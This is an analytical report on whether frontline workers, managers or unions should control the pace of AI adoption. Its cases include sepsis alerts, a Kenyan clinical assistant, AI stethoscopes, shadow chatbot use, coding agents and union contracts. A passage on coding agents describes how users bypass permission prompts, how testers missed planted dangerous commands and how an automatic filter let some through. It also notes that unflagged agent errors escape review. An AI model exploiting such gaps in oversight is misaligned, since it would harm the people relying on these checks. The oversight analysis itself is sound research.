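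One of the emergency doctors who received the phone calls from Sepsis Watch described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call an hour later, although a doctor who orders them is already thinking about infection. This was plausible, because the developers had included clinicians' own actions among the model's inputs to make it more accurate. A doctor also remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. The doctors could therefore see false alarms, redundant alarms and missed cases, which the weekly reports to the committee did not separate out.

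Katherine Kellogg, who studies work and technology at MIT, explained this kind of resistance in *AI on the Front Lines* (2022), written with Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu of the Sepsis Watch team. They argue that the people who have to use an AI tool often take on extra work, such as entering data or answering alerts, while the benefit goes to the organisation or another department. The tool may also threaten their control over their own decisions. The article advises developers to make sure users themselves benefit, reduce the work the tool requires, and protect users' autonomy.

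After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients the doctors had already treated or cleared of sepsis. The interviews also show how hard a vote would be to interpret. The nurses had gained an interesting new role and would probably have voted to expand the tool. The doctors might have voted to hold it back because of the interruptions, even if it was helping patients. They thought it would be more useful to junior doctors or in hospitals with less experience of sepsis, which may have been true. A vote to delay would have mixed safety concerns with objections to the workload, so a committee would have had to ask the doctors for their reasons.

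The nurses lacked the standing to challenge doctors. One said that she did not argue when a doctor was not worried, because the doctor knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Some waited for more information to appear in the record before phoning, which lost some of the time the early warning had given them. The sample was only 15 people, four of whom had helped to design the programme, so opinion across the department may have been less favourable than in the interviews.

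### AI Consult

Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda gave the officers AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when they clicked a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this first version in about 60 percent of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers every visit from February to October 2024 and reports that use rose from 4 to 47 percent. The 60 percent figure may come from a later month or a different way of counting. According to the second paper, a tool that waits for clinicians to ask will go unused when they are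 overconfident.

Penda's second version, in January 2025, automatically checked each visit in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a window that clinicians had to acknowledge before continuing, but they could leave their decision unchanged.

Clinicians' reactions changed the tool in several ways. In early tests, red alerts kept appearing because patients' histories were incomplete, so Penda relaxed the threshold to match what its clinicians could realistically record. After surveys and discussions, it also stopped the tool from calling for tests that its clinics did not offer. When Penda staff sat with clinicians at every clinic, they found that advice was arriving too late to be useful because many clinicians were now using the system at once, a problem that testing before the launch had missed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three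 seconds.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the others, it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At the start, clinicians who could see the alerts left nearly as many red alerts, which are serious warnings, unresolved as those who could not. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert.

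Managers considered whether clinicians had missed the alerts, not read them, or disagreed with them. They reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and set out to get clinicians to act on them. Respected clinicians at each clinic coached their colleagues, and Penda sent everyone with the tool their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent in the group without it.

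Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. From March onwards, when the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (in roughly 29 percent of visits rather than 35) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (49 percent rather than 57). In the first month, the reductions were only 6 and 4 percent, which could have been chance.

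This is some evidence that coaching worked, but Penda also made the tool faster during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to it. The ratings have weaknesses too, since doctors judged written notes and two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

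*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a stricter trial that started four days after that rollout ended. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised the 103 clinical officers who treated them to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction, giving 23 percent lower odds of failure with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, though it was too small to detect rare harms.

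The two studies are compatible. Doctors in the first found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2 percent of patients in the second had a treatment failure, so most such errors did not lead to a failure within two weeks. If 13 percent fewer errors meant 13 percent fewer failures, the failure rate would fall from 2 to about 1.74 percent. Detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients in each group, before adjusting for each clinician treating many patients. The trial had fewer than 5,000 in each because its designers had planned to detect a halving of the failure rate.

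The results also bear on whether clinicians override an AI for good reasons. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 92 percent as fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

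The main failing of Penda's clinicians was ignoring good advice, the opposite of automation bias. The panel worked from records, so it might have missed a good reason for ignoring the advice, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But the clinicians clearly missed much of the tool's benefit when nobody pressed them to use it, and the trial offered them no incentives to do so.

### Clinicians or their managers?

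Clinicians had a lot of influence at Penda, but they did not lead the rollout. The quality team wrote the specification. Managers decided when to introduce the tool and to give it to a random half of the clinicians. They also judged that leaving alerts unresolved was a problem, and ranked the people who did it. Robert Korom, one of Penda's clinical leaders, told Time, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." Clinicians could override any alert, though after March an override counted against their score.

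Of the powers described earlier, Penda's staff had consultation and override. Duke's staff had somewhat more, including helping to design the system, having the nurses who used it approve an update, and having their leaders sit on a committee. Neither group had a recognised right to delay the rollout to the next site, the kind some nurses' unions try to put into contracts.

Penda's method also depended on the managers' review of the alerts. If the alerts had been poor, the coaching and rankings would have pushed clinicians to follow bad advice, and the falling rate of unresolved alerts would have looked like success. An outside panel later confirmed that most red alerts were sound, but Penda had already been pressing clinicians to follow them for weeks. A more cautious version would let clinicians vote on whether the alerts were worth following before anyone scored clinicians on it.

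Practitioners' caution may have left some patients at Penda worse off. If Korom and colleagues' estimates are right, using AI Consult throughout Penda would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic and 29,000 treatment errors a year, so each month of delay would mean about 1,800 more diagnostic errors and 2,400 more treatment errors. The Nature Medicine trial suggests that few of these errors would have made a patient visibly worse within two weeks. A month's delay therefore probably did little short-term harm to patients' health, despite the large number of errors.

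### The stethoscopes that practices stopped using

TRICORDER, a trial in British general practice, tested a stethoscope with three algorithms for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. Under the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, clinicians used it at their own discretion, with a guideline that the regional health system's executive board had approved. The board controlled deployment, but doctors could take up or abandon the device.

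Early reports were enthusiastic. At a conference in August 2025, the researchers announced that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients to be diagnosed with heart failure in the next 12 months, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. The figures were 3.45 for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and 1.92 for valve disease. According to the same announcement, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it after a year, and two thirds of the people flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it.

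*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, published in The Lancet, reports the full results of the trial, which randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and 109 to carry on as usual. Practices with the device detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Detection of the other two conditions did not rise significantly either, according to Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* still opens by saying that the device finds these conditions "faster and more frequently", before explaining that heart failure diagnoses did not significantly increase overall.

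One explanation is that doctors hardly used the device. The 972 clinicians who tried it recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, enough to cover at most 1.8 percent of them. On this view, the device works, and patients missed out because practices gave it up. Mihir Kelshiker, who helped to lead the trial, said in Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to routine care. That fits Kellogg's account, since the doctor does the extra work and the benefit goes to the patient and to the hospital that avoids an emergency admission.

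But low use cannot easily explain the whole gap between the two sets of results. If the device really did make a diagnosis of heart failure 2.33 times as likely, and the examined patients would otherwise have accounted for 5 percent of the practices' diagnoses, total diagnoses would have risen by almost 7 percent. The upper end of the trial's interval is only a 2 percent rise, which would mean the examined patients would otherwise have accounted for no more than about 1.5 percent of diagnoses. Most of these patients had symptoms such as breathlessness, so their share was probably much larger.

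More likely, the 2.33 partly reflects which patients the doctors chose to examine. A doctor who already suspects heart failure is more likely to use the device and to order the tests that confirm it. Comparing patients with similar records does not remove this difference, because the doctor's suspicion may not be in the record. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, also points out that the device has to be better than a doctor with an ordinary stethoscope, and that taking a pulse already reveals the most important irregular rhythm.

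TRICORDER therefore cannot measure what patients lost, if anything, when practices stopped using the device. The practices may have abandoned something valuable or saved their patients from unnecessary tests, and they were poorly placed to know which. Each clinician used the device 13 times on average, far too few to show whether it found heart failure that the doctor would have missed, but the extra minutes in each appointment were obvious from the first day.

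## Do practitioners adopt AI cautiously when the choice is theirs?

Some British general practices gave up the AI stethoscope because it made appointments longer. Around the same time, many British doctors began using ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which shorten the working day, and few waited for an employer to tell them to. The argument for practitioner control assumes that people who deal with individual cases would choose a careful pace. Doctors' use of chatbots and programmers' use of AI agents test that assumption, because both groups have largely chosen for themselves.

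### Unapproved tools

*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of 1,005 British GPs in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those who did, 35 percent used it to write notes after appointments, 27 percent to suggest a diagnosis and 24 percent to suggest treatments. Only 3 percent of all the GPs said their employer had prohibited the tools, but 85 percent said it had not encouraged them and 95 percent had no professional training in using them. Charlotte Blease, who led the study, said doctors use the tools "because they help — not because anyone told them to", according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025).

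An employer that says nothing about a tool hasn't approved it, though staff may take silence for consent. Three other surveys dealt more directly with tools the employer had not supplied. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* covers a poll by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, and the Royal College of General Practitioners. The Royal College of Physicians' *‘The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI’* (2026) reports on a survey of the college's members. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026) describes a US survey commissioned by the company, which publishes medical reference tools.

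| Survey | Who answered | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Services Journal | About 2,100 British GPs, 2025 | Tools they had obtained themselves | 15% |
| Royal College of Physicians | 305 British physicians, June 2025 | "Personal access" to AI tools for clinical questions | 69% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 American health workers, half of them administrators, December 2025 | Unauthorised AI tools at work | 17% |

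The physicians' figure of 69 percent is probably too high. The Royal College of Physicians emailed 18,808 members, and 571 told it how often they used AI in clinical practice. It reports that 30 percent never did, 33 percent rarely did, and 16 percent did every day. Only 305 people answered the question about personal access. If the other 266 never used AI in that way, the share would fall to 37 percent. Members interested in AI were also more likely to reply.

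Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals and benefits if managers worry about free chatbots. Its survey is more useful for understanding why people use unapproved tools. Of those who had used them, 45 percent mainly wanted to work faster and 24 percent thought the tools were better than approved ones. About one respondent in ten had used an unapproved tool in direct patient care, according to the research firm EMARKETER.

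*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians who used AI at work. The questionnaire asked how AI had changed their tasks, and many volunteered that they used ChatGPT on private devices and personal accounts. They used it to get a second opinion, look up rare diseases and draft messages to patients, often because the hospital's own systems did not meet the need. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, and the sample excluded doctors who didn't use AI, so the study is better evidence of why doctors turn to shadow use than of how common it is.

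Doctors have adopted AI quickly despite worrying about it. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80 percent of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Yet 40 percent were as concerned as they were excited, and 88 percent had at least mild concerns about losing skills. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, cites a survey in which only 1 percent of doctors said they would follow an AI they disagreed with. The planted-error experiments suggest that many doctors are more easily swayed than this implies, perhaps because those who are unsure have no firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

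Software developers show a similar pattern. DX, a company that measures the work of programming teams, finds from usage records that 95 percent of developers use AI, and that even some of the remaining 5 percent put AI-generated code into live products. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), a survey of more than 500 engineers and engineering leaders in Britain and the United States, concludes that people are working out how to use agents "mostly alone and often guessing". Temporal sells software to engineers, and its survey did not ask whether employers had approved the agents. Still, it describes a profession in which individuals are setting the pace of adoption.

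None of these surveys can show whether anyone came to harm. A GP who asked ChatGPT about one rare disease last year counts the same as one who asks about every patient. Respondents can't report errors they failed to notice, and nobody knows what respondents would have done without the chatbot, which may have suggested a diagnosis they had missed. The larger problem is that when staff use their own phones and accounts, the hospital has no records to pool and compare with patients' outcomes.

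*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, though nobody at the meeting had decided to use it. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation list. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

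### How programmers supervise agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before each command or file change, so its records show how carefully people check an AI when they control the checks.

Practitioners do little checking when an AI agent asks for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks bypassed. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. They apparently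 paid attention when a decision was worth making and stopped because the requests came dozens of times a day.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the filter would have allowed, so adding a human check to the filter would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

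The testers were probably less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic published the result to justify making the filter the default, a change that also lets its agent work longer and the company sell more computing time. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no such financial interest, accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the filter let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

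Habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

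The records are weaker evidence of how thoroughly developers read the code that agents write. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. So developers still did some review, but the extra review did not keep up with the extra faults.

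### METR's trial and its sequels

Developers who choose their own pace also have to judge whether the tool helps. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested that judgement with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 planned tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

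The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but even the lower end contradicts their belief that AI had saved time.

Time is easier to judge than safety, and these were experts working on familiar code, so the result is a reason against letting staff expand a tool's use because it feels useful. It doesn't support letting outsiders decide instead. Economists had predicted that tasks would take 39 percent less time and machine-learning experts 38 percent less, and both were further from the truth than the developers.

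The slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, though the interval was from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half their tasks and for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI.

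This matters for hospitals too, because if staff refuse to work without an AI tool, there is no comparison group just when one would be most useful.

Developers were better at identifying which tasks suited AI than at estimating how much it helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up data, estimated a speedup of 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

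In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had improved their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

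The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same eight-hour task of making a program run faster. People with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the experiment measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole. AI very probably speeds developers up now, but their own estimates of how much are still unreliable.

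### Why individual choice runs fast

People can adopt AI faster than any of them would like. Suppose ten developers maintain a system together, and each can either read all the code their agents write or skim it. Skimming saves a developer five hours a week but lets through bugs that take eight hours to repair, and the team shares the repairs equally. A developer who skims saves five hours and spends 0.8 hours on the repairs she causes, so skimming saves her time whatever the others do. If all ten skim, each saves five hours and spends eight on repairs. Each would be three hours better off if everyone read the code, but nobody gains by being the only one to read it.

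Heavy workloads make the five hours more tempting, and a doctor who is running late can welcome the time saved without believing that the tool is safe. In the January 2025 survey, 71 percent of the GPs who used generative AI said it reduced their workload. According to the Royal College of General Practitioners, one senior GP told the later poll's researchers that an AI note-taker saved about an hour of administration a day.

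Practitioners also compete with their colleagues. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a survey of almost 50,000 workers by the consultancy PwC, in which 58 percent of daily AI users said AI improved their job security and 52 percent linked it to higher pay. These are users' own impressions, and better-paid people may simply use AI more. But workers who believe their colleagues are getting ahead with AI have a reason to use it, even if they are wrong.

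Employers can add to the pressure by ranking staff. When Penda coached its clinicians and ranked them by unresolved alerts, they left about half as many unresolved. Managers who ranked staff by how much they used AI would reward fast adoption, even by people who would have preferred to wait.

### Deciding together

A team vote could solve the ten developers' problem. Each would vote to require everyone to read the code, because that would save each of them three hours a week. The vote works because the team does its own repairs. If customers or another department suffered half the damage, each developer would save five hours by skimming and spend only four on repairs, so the team would vote to skim. A team vote corrects the harm that colleagues do to one another, but it doesn't account for harm to people who have no vote.

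Open-source projects are the closest working example of practitioners controlling AI adoption, because their maintainers can reject AI-written changes on behalf of everyone who works on the code. At Duke, the nurses who approved an update to Sepsis Watch also decided for everyone who used the tool. We can't tell from either case how fast AI would have spread if each person had decided alone.

Employers also set shared rules. Anthropic says Garner Health made its automatic filter the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the filter because constant requests pushed its engineers to bypass the checks. By Anthropic's measurements, engineers who had bypassed every check became safer when their company chose for them, although managers decided without a staff vote.

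In the American Medical Association's survey, 85 percent of physicians wanted a say in decisions about AI in their practice, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*. In a British survey by King's College London, only 17 percent of people thought doctors should be free to choose AI tools without official approval. Neither figure shows that a committee would adopt AI more slowly than its members would. But the physicians' other answers suggest that a committee could help with proof of safety and effectiveness, which 88 percent called important to adoption, and with privacy assurances, which 86 percent called important, since a single doctor can't produce either.

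A collective delay can also push staff toward unapproved tools. Suppose a ward's staff vote to hold back an approved note-taking tool for six months because it sometimes leaves out a drug. Nurses who are short of time may paste their notes into a chatbot instead, which could make the same omission and would leave the ward no record of it. About 80 percent of American health executives said in August 2025 that they were only starting to implement AI or cautiously evaluating it, EMARKETER reports, and four months later 17 percent of staff in the Wolters Kluwer survey admitted to using unapproved tools. The two surveys can't prove that the executives' caution led staff to use those tools, but a ward that votes for delay should expect some unapproved use.

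### When nobody sees the case

AI agents now do whole tasks, which weakens the idea that practitioners are the ones who see individual cases. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions its models took through other companies' software. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex, so people were least involved in the tasks where mistakes would be hardest to find. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible.

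Agents have since become more independent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly improving at the kinds of work AI research requires, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Jellyfish, a firm that sells such measurements, reports that agents now open nearly half of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at the companies that use AI most. Agents still need more help in everyday work than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates the length of task agents can reliably finish by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google.

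Even so, the human part of the job is changing. METR (2026) had a few staff play a game that simulated working with agents much more capable than those of February 2026. In the game, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, and in the morning people spent their time understanding or checking the results. The programmer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a further step, "management by exception", in which agents work through a queue and a person steps in only when something fails.

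The cases an AI agent refers to staff are a biased sample of its work. A hospital agent might arrange 1,000 discharges a month and pass the 50 it is unsure about to a nurse. If it also makes 20 mistakes that it doesn't flag, such as leaving out a home visit, all 20 are among the 950 cases the nurse never sees, and she could work with the agent for years and think it reliable. Duke's clinical leaders had the same blind spot when they reviewed only the patients that Sepsis Watch had flagged. If the nurse instead received 50 cases chosen at random, she would have about a 64 percent chance each month of getting at least one of the mistakes. She would still have to recognise it from a record, without having met the patient.

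Hospitals are already introducing agents of this kind. Brinsa lists scheduling, requests for insurers' approval, patient flow and discharge planning among their tasks. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that in a survey of 250 American health care leaders by the security company Imprivata, 72 percent said their organisations had at least occasionally deployed AI without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells software that controls who can log in to hospital systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

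It is hard to say who is closest to the work of an AI agent that handles hospital discharges. An engineer can read the log of every discharge but has never worked on a ward, while a nurse knows the ward but handles only the cases the agent refers to her. The first person to notice a missing home visit may be the patient, or the GP who sees the patient a month later, and neither would have a say in a vote among the ward's staff.

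## What do union contracts let workers decide about AI?

A staff vote on an AI system binds the employer only if the employer has promised to respect the vote or is legally required to. In the United States, that promise is usually part of a union contract, which the union and employer negotiate every few years. If they disagree about what the contract requires, an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept, settles the dispute. Since 2024, nurses and journalists have won several clauses specifically about AI. Most entitle workers to a warning or a hearing, and very few let them block the use of AI.

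### From a discussion to a veto

Harvard University's offer to one of its unions shows how little a contract can grant. Harvard rejected the union's proposed contract language on AI. Its own *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* would leave the university free to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns at a joint committee, and Harvard would discuss any AI use that directly affected members' working conditions, but it would negotiate over the effects only as far as federal labour law already required. Other universities are having similar arguments. For *Professor Claude?*, Franklin (2026) spoke to union leaders at the University of Pittsburgh and Pennsylvania's state universities who want new contracts to protect them against AI teachers and evaluators.

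A union contract can require an employer to give notice of new AI. In 2025 Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that runs hospitals and sells health insurance, reached an agreement on AI with a group of its unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reprints the text. Kaiser must "inform the union, per local practice, of any new AI technology" that it will use to monitor productivity or performance. The agreement sets no notice period, so depending on local practice, a union could get a month's warning in one region and an email on the day in another.

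The political news organisation Politico accepted a stricter duty in its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024. It must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). It must also keep AI used in newsgathering under human oversight and within its own ethical standards. If Politico complies, the notice delays a tool by 60 days, or longer if Politico has to wait for bargaining to end.

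The 2025 nurses' contract at South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, part of the Northwell chain, lets nurses "review and make recommendations" before and during the introduction of any AI that could affect them, though the hospital may ignore their recommendations. *Northwell/South Shore University Hospital Nurses Ratify Contract That Protects Patient Care*, published by the New York State Nurses Association, a union, calls this the first such clause in a New York nurses' contract. How much the nurses can learn depends on what the hospital lets them see. The results of a silent trial could show them how often a sepsis tool had missed a patient, but a vendor's presentation would tell them much less.

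Several contracts word the right to override AI more vaguely. Kaiser's agreement describes AI as a complement to professional judgement, "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but leaves open who decides what is appropriate. About 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified their first agreement on AI in October 2026. According to their union, the agreement protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*).

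Other unions have announced AI clauses without making clear what power they won. More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, went on strike in early 2026 and won what Fortune (2026) describes as the first "safeguards" on AI in their contract. The nurses' union at Munson Hospital in Michigan announced "guardrails" on AI and other technology, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). Either word could mean anything from a right to be notified about a new tool to a right to veto it. Munson's nurses bargained at a good time, because the hospital had not yet bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nursing and had no launch date to defend.

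Outside health care and news, the contract that film and television writers won after their 2023 strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software. That slows adoption among writers who dislike the tools, but not among their colleagues. Kochan and colleagues also mention an agreement between UNITE HERE, a union of hotel and catering workers, and Aramark, which runs catering at ballparks and convention centres. It sets out how workers and managers should negotiate over new technology at each site. If those local talks cover timing, the agreement could produce the site-by-site deployment that supporters of practitioner control want.

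The union contract that comes closest to a veto over AI is at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to National Nurses United, the 2024 contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. The hospital did not respond to Healthcare Brew, so this is only the union's reading. The California Nurses Association had demanded the same power for all its members that year, saying workers should "be empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024).

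Even a veto could miss AI that arrives inside software the hospital already has. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Epic, whose patient records many American hospitals use, says it "moved quickly to embed" AI throughout its products. Hannah Drummond, a nurse and union representative at Mission, told Healthcare Brew that a hospital can opt out of Epic's AI. But somebody has to notice a new feature before the hospital can decline it.

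| Power | Example | What workers can do | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Harvard's proposal | Raise concerns at a committee | None |
| Notice | Kaiser's agreement | Learn about new AI that monitors them | None by itself |
| Notice and bargaining | Politico | Get 60 days' warning and negotiate | A delay of at least 60 days, if the employer complies |
| Review before use | South Shore | Examine a tool and recommend changes | Only if managers listen |
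| Joint committee | Kaiser's task force | Fill half the seats on a body that recommends | Only if managers listen |
| Override | Kaiser's agreement | Intervene in a single case, "as appropriate" | None |
| Choosing whether to use | Film and television writers | Decline to use AI software | Slower adoption |
| Veto | Mission, on the union's account | Refuse approval | Can stop deployment |

### Partnership at Kaiser Permanente

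Kaiser has more than 240,000 employees and insures 12.9 million people. Since 1997 it has run the longest-lasting partnership between managers and unions in the United States. The unions in the partnership split into two groups in 2018. One group, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. In 2025 Kaiser and the Alliance set up a group to negotiate over AI, with 17 representatives from each side. It met six times between May and August, for a total of more than 150 hours.

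Kochan and colleagues, who study employment relations, sat in on these talks. Before the talks, Kochan advised both sides to involve workers in every stage of AI, from defining the problem to helping those whose jobs change. The researchers could attend the unions' private meetings but not management's, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the report. Their account may therefore be more sympathetic to worker involvement than an outsider's, and it explains the managers' reasoning in less detail than the unions'.

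Under the agreement, a task force of five union and five management members will discuss AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions. It will hear about planned rollouts, help fix problems with them, identify training needs and make recommendations. The agreement also covers Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which frontline workers and managers from one department meet regularly to improve how they work. These teams will get training in innovation and a better system for sharing ideas, so that a good use of AI in one clinic can spread to others.

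The agreement gives the Alliance's members influence over what Kaiser deploys but very little control over when, because neither body can delay a rollout. The task force only recommends, and the teams mainly propose new uses. The agreement is also partly meant to make AI spread faster, since the task force's expected outcomes include "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation". Patients may still benefit. If nurses choose which problems AI should solve, the tools they get may suit the work better, and Penda's experience suggests that slow adoption can leave errors uncorrected.

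The hardest argument was about when to involve workers. Unions and managers both accepted early involvement in principle, and some union representatives thought existing agreements already required it "at inception", which they took to mean when someone defines the problem that a tool might solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for implementation. For the sepsis software, the unions' definition would have let nurses ask whether the hospital needed a prediction tool or more staff at night, while the managers' would have brought them in to discuss which ward went first. Most questions of pace come up during implementation planning, but by then the hospital has usually bought the software, and a manager who has paid for 20 wards has a reason to use it in all of them.

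Managers had practical objections. Kaiser's regions make many technology decisions separately, some of them confidential, and the managers doubted that busy union representatives could quickly assess unfamiliar products. One warned that a written promise of involvement at inception would lead to many formal complaints, because pilots start in too many places for anyone to be sure of catching each one at the beginning. The final text omits the word "inception" and instead promises to use employees' input in the "lifecycle" of AI, which "may include" identifying the problem.

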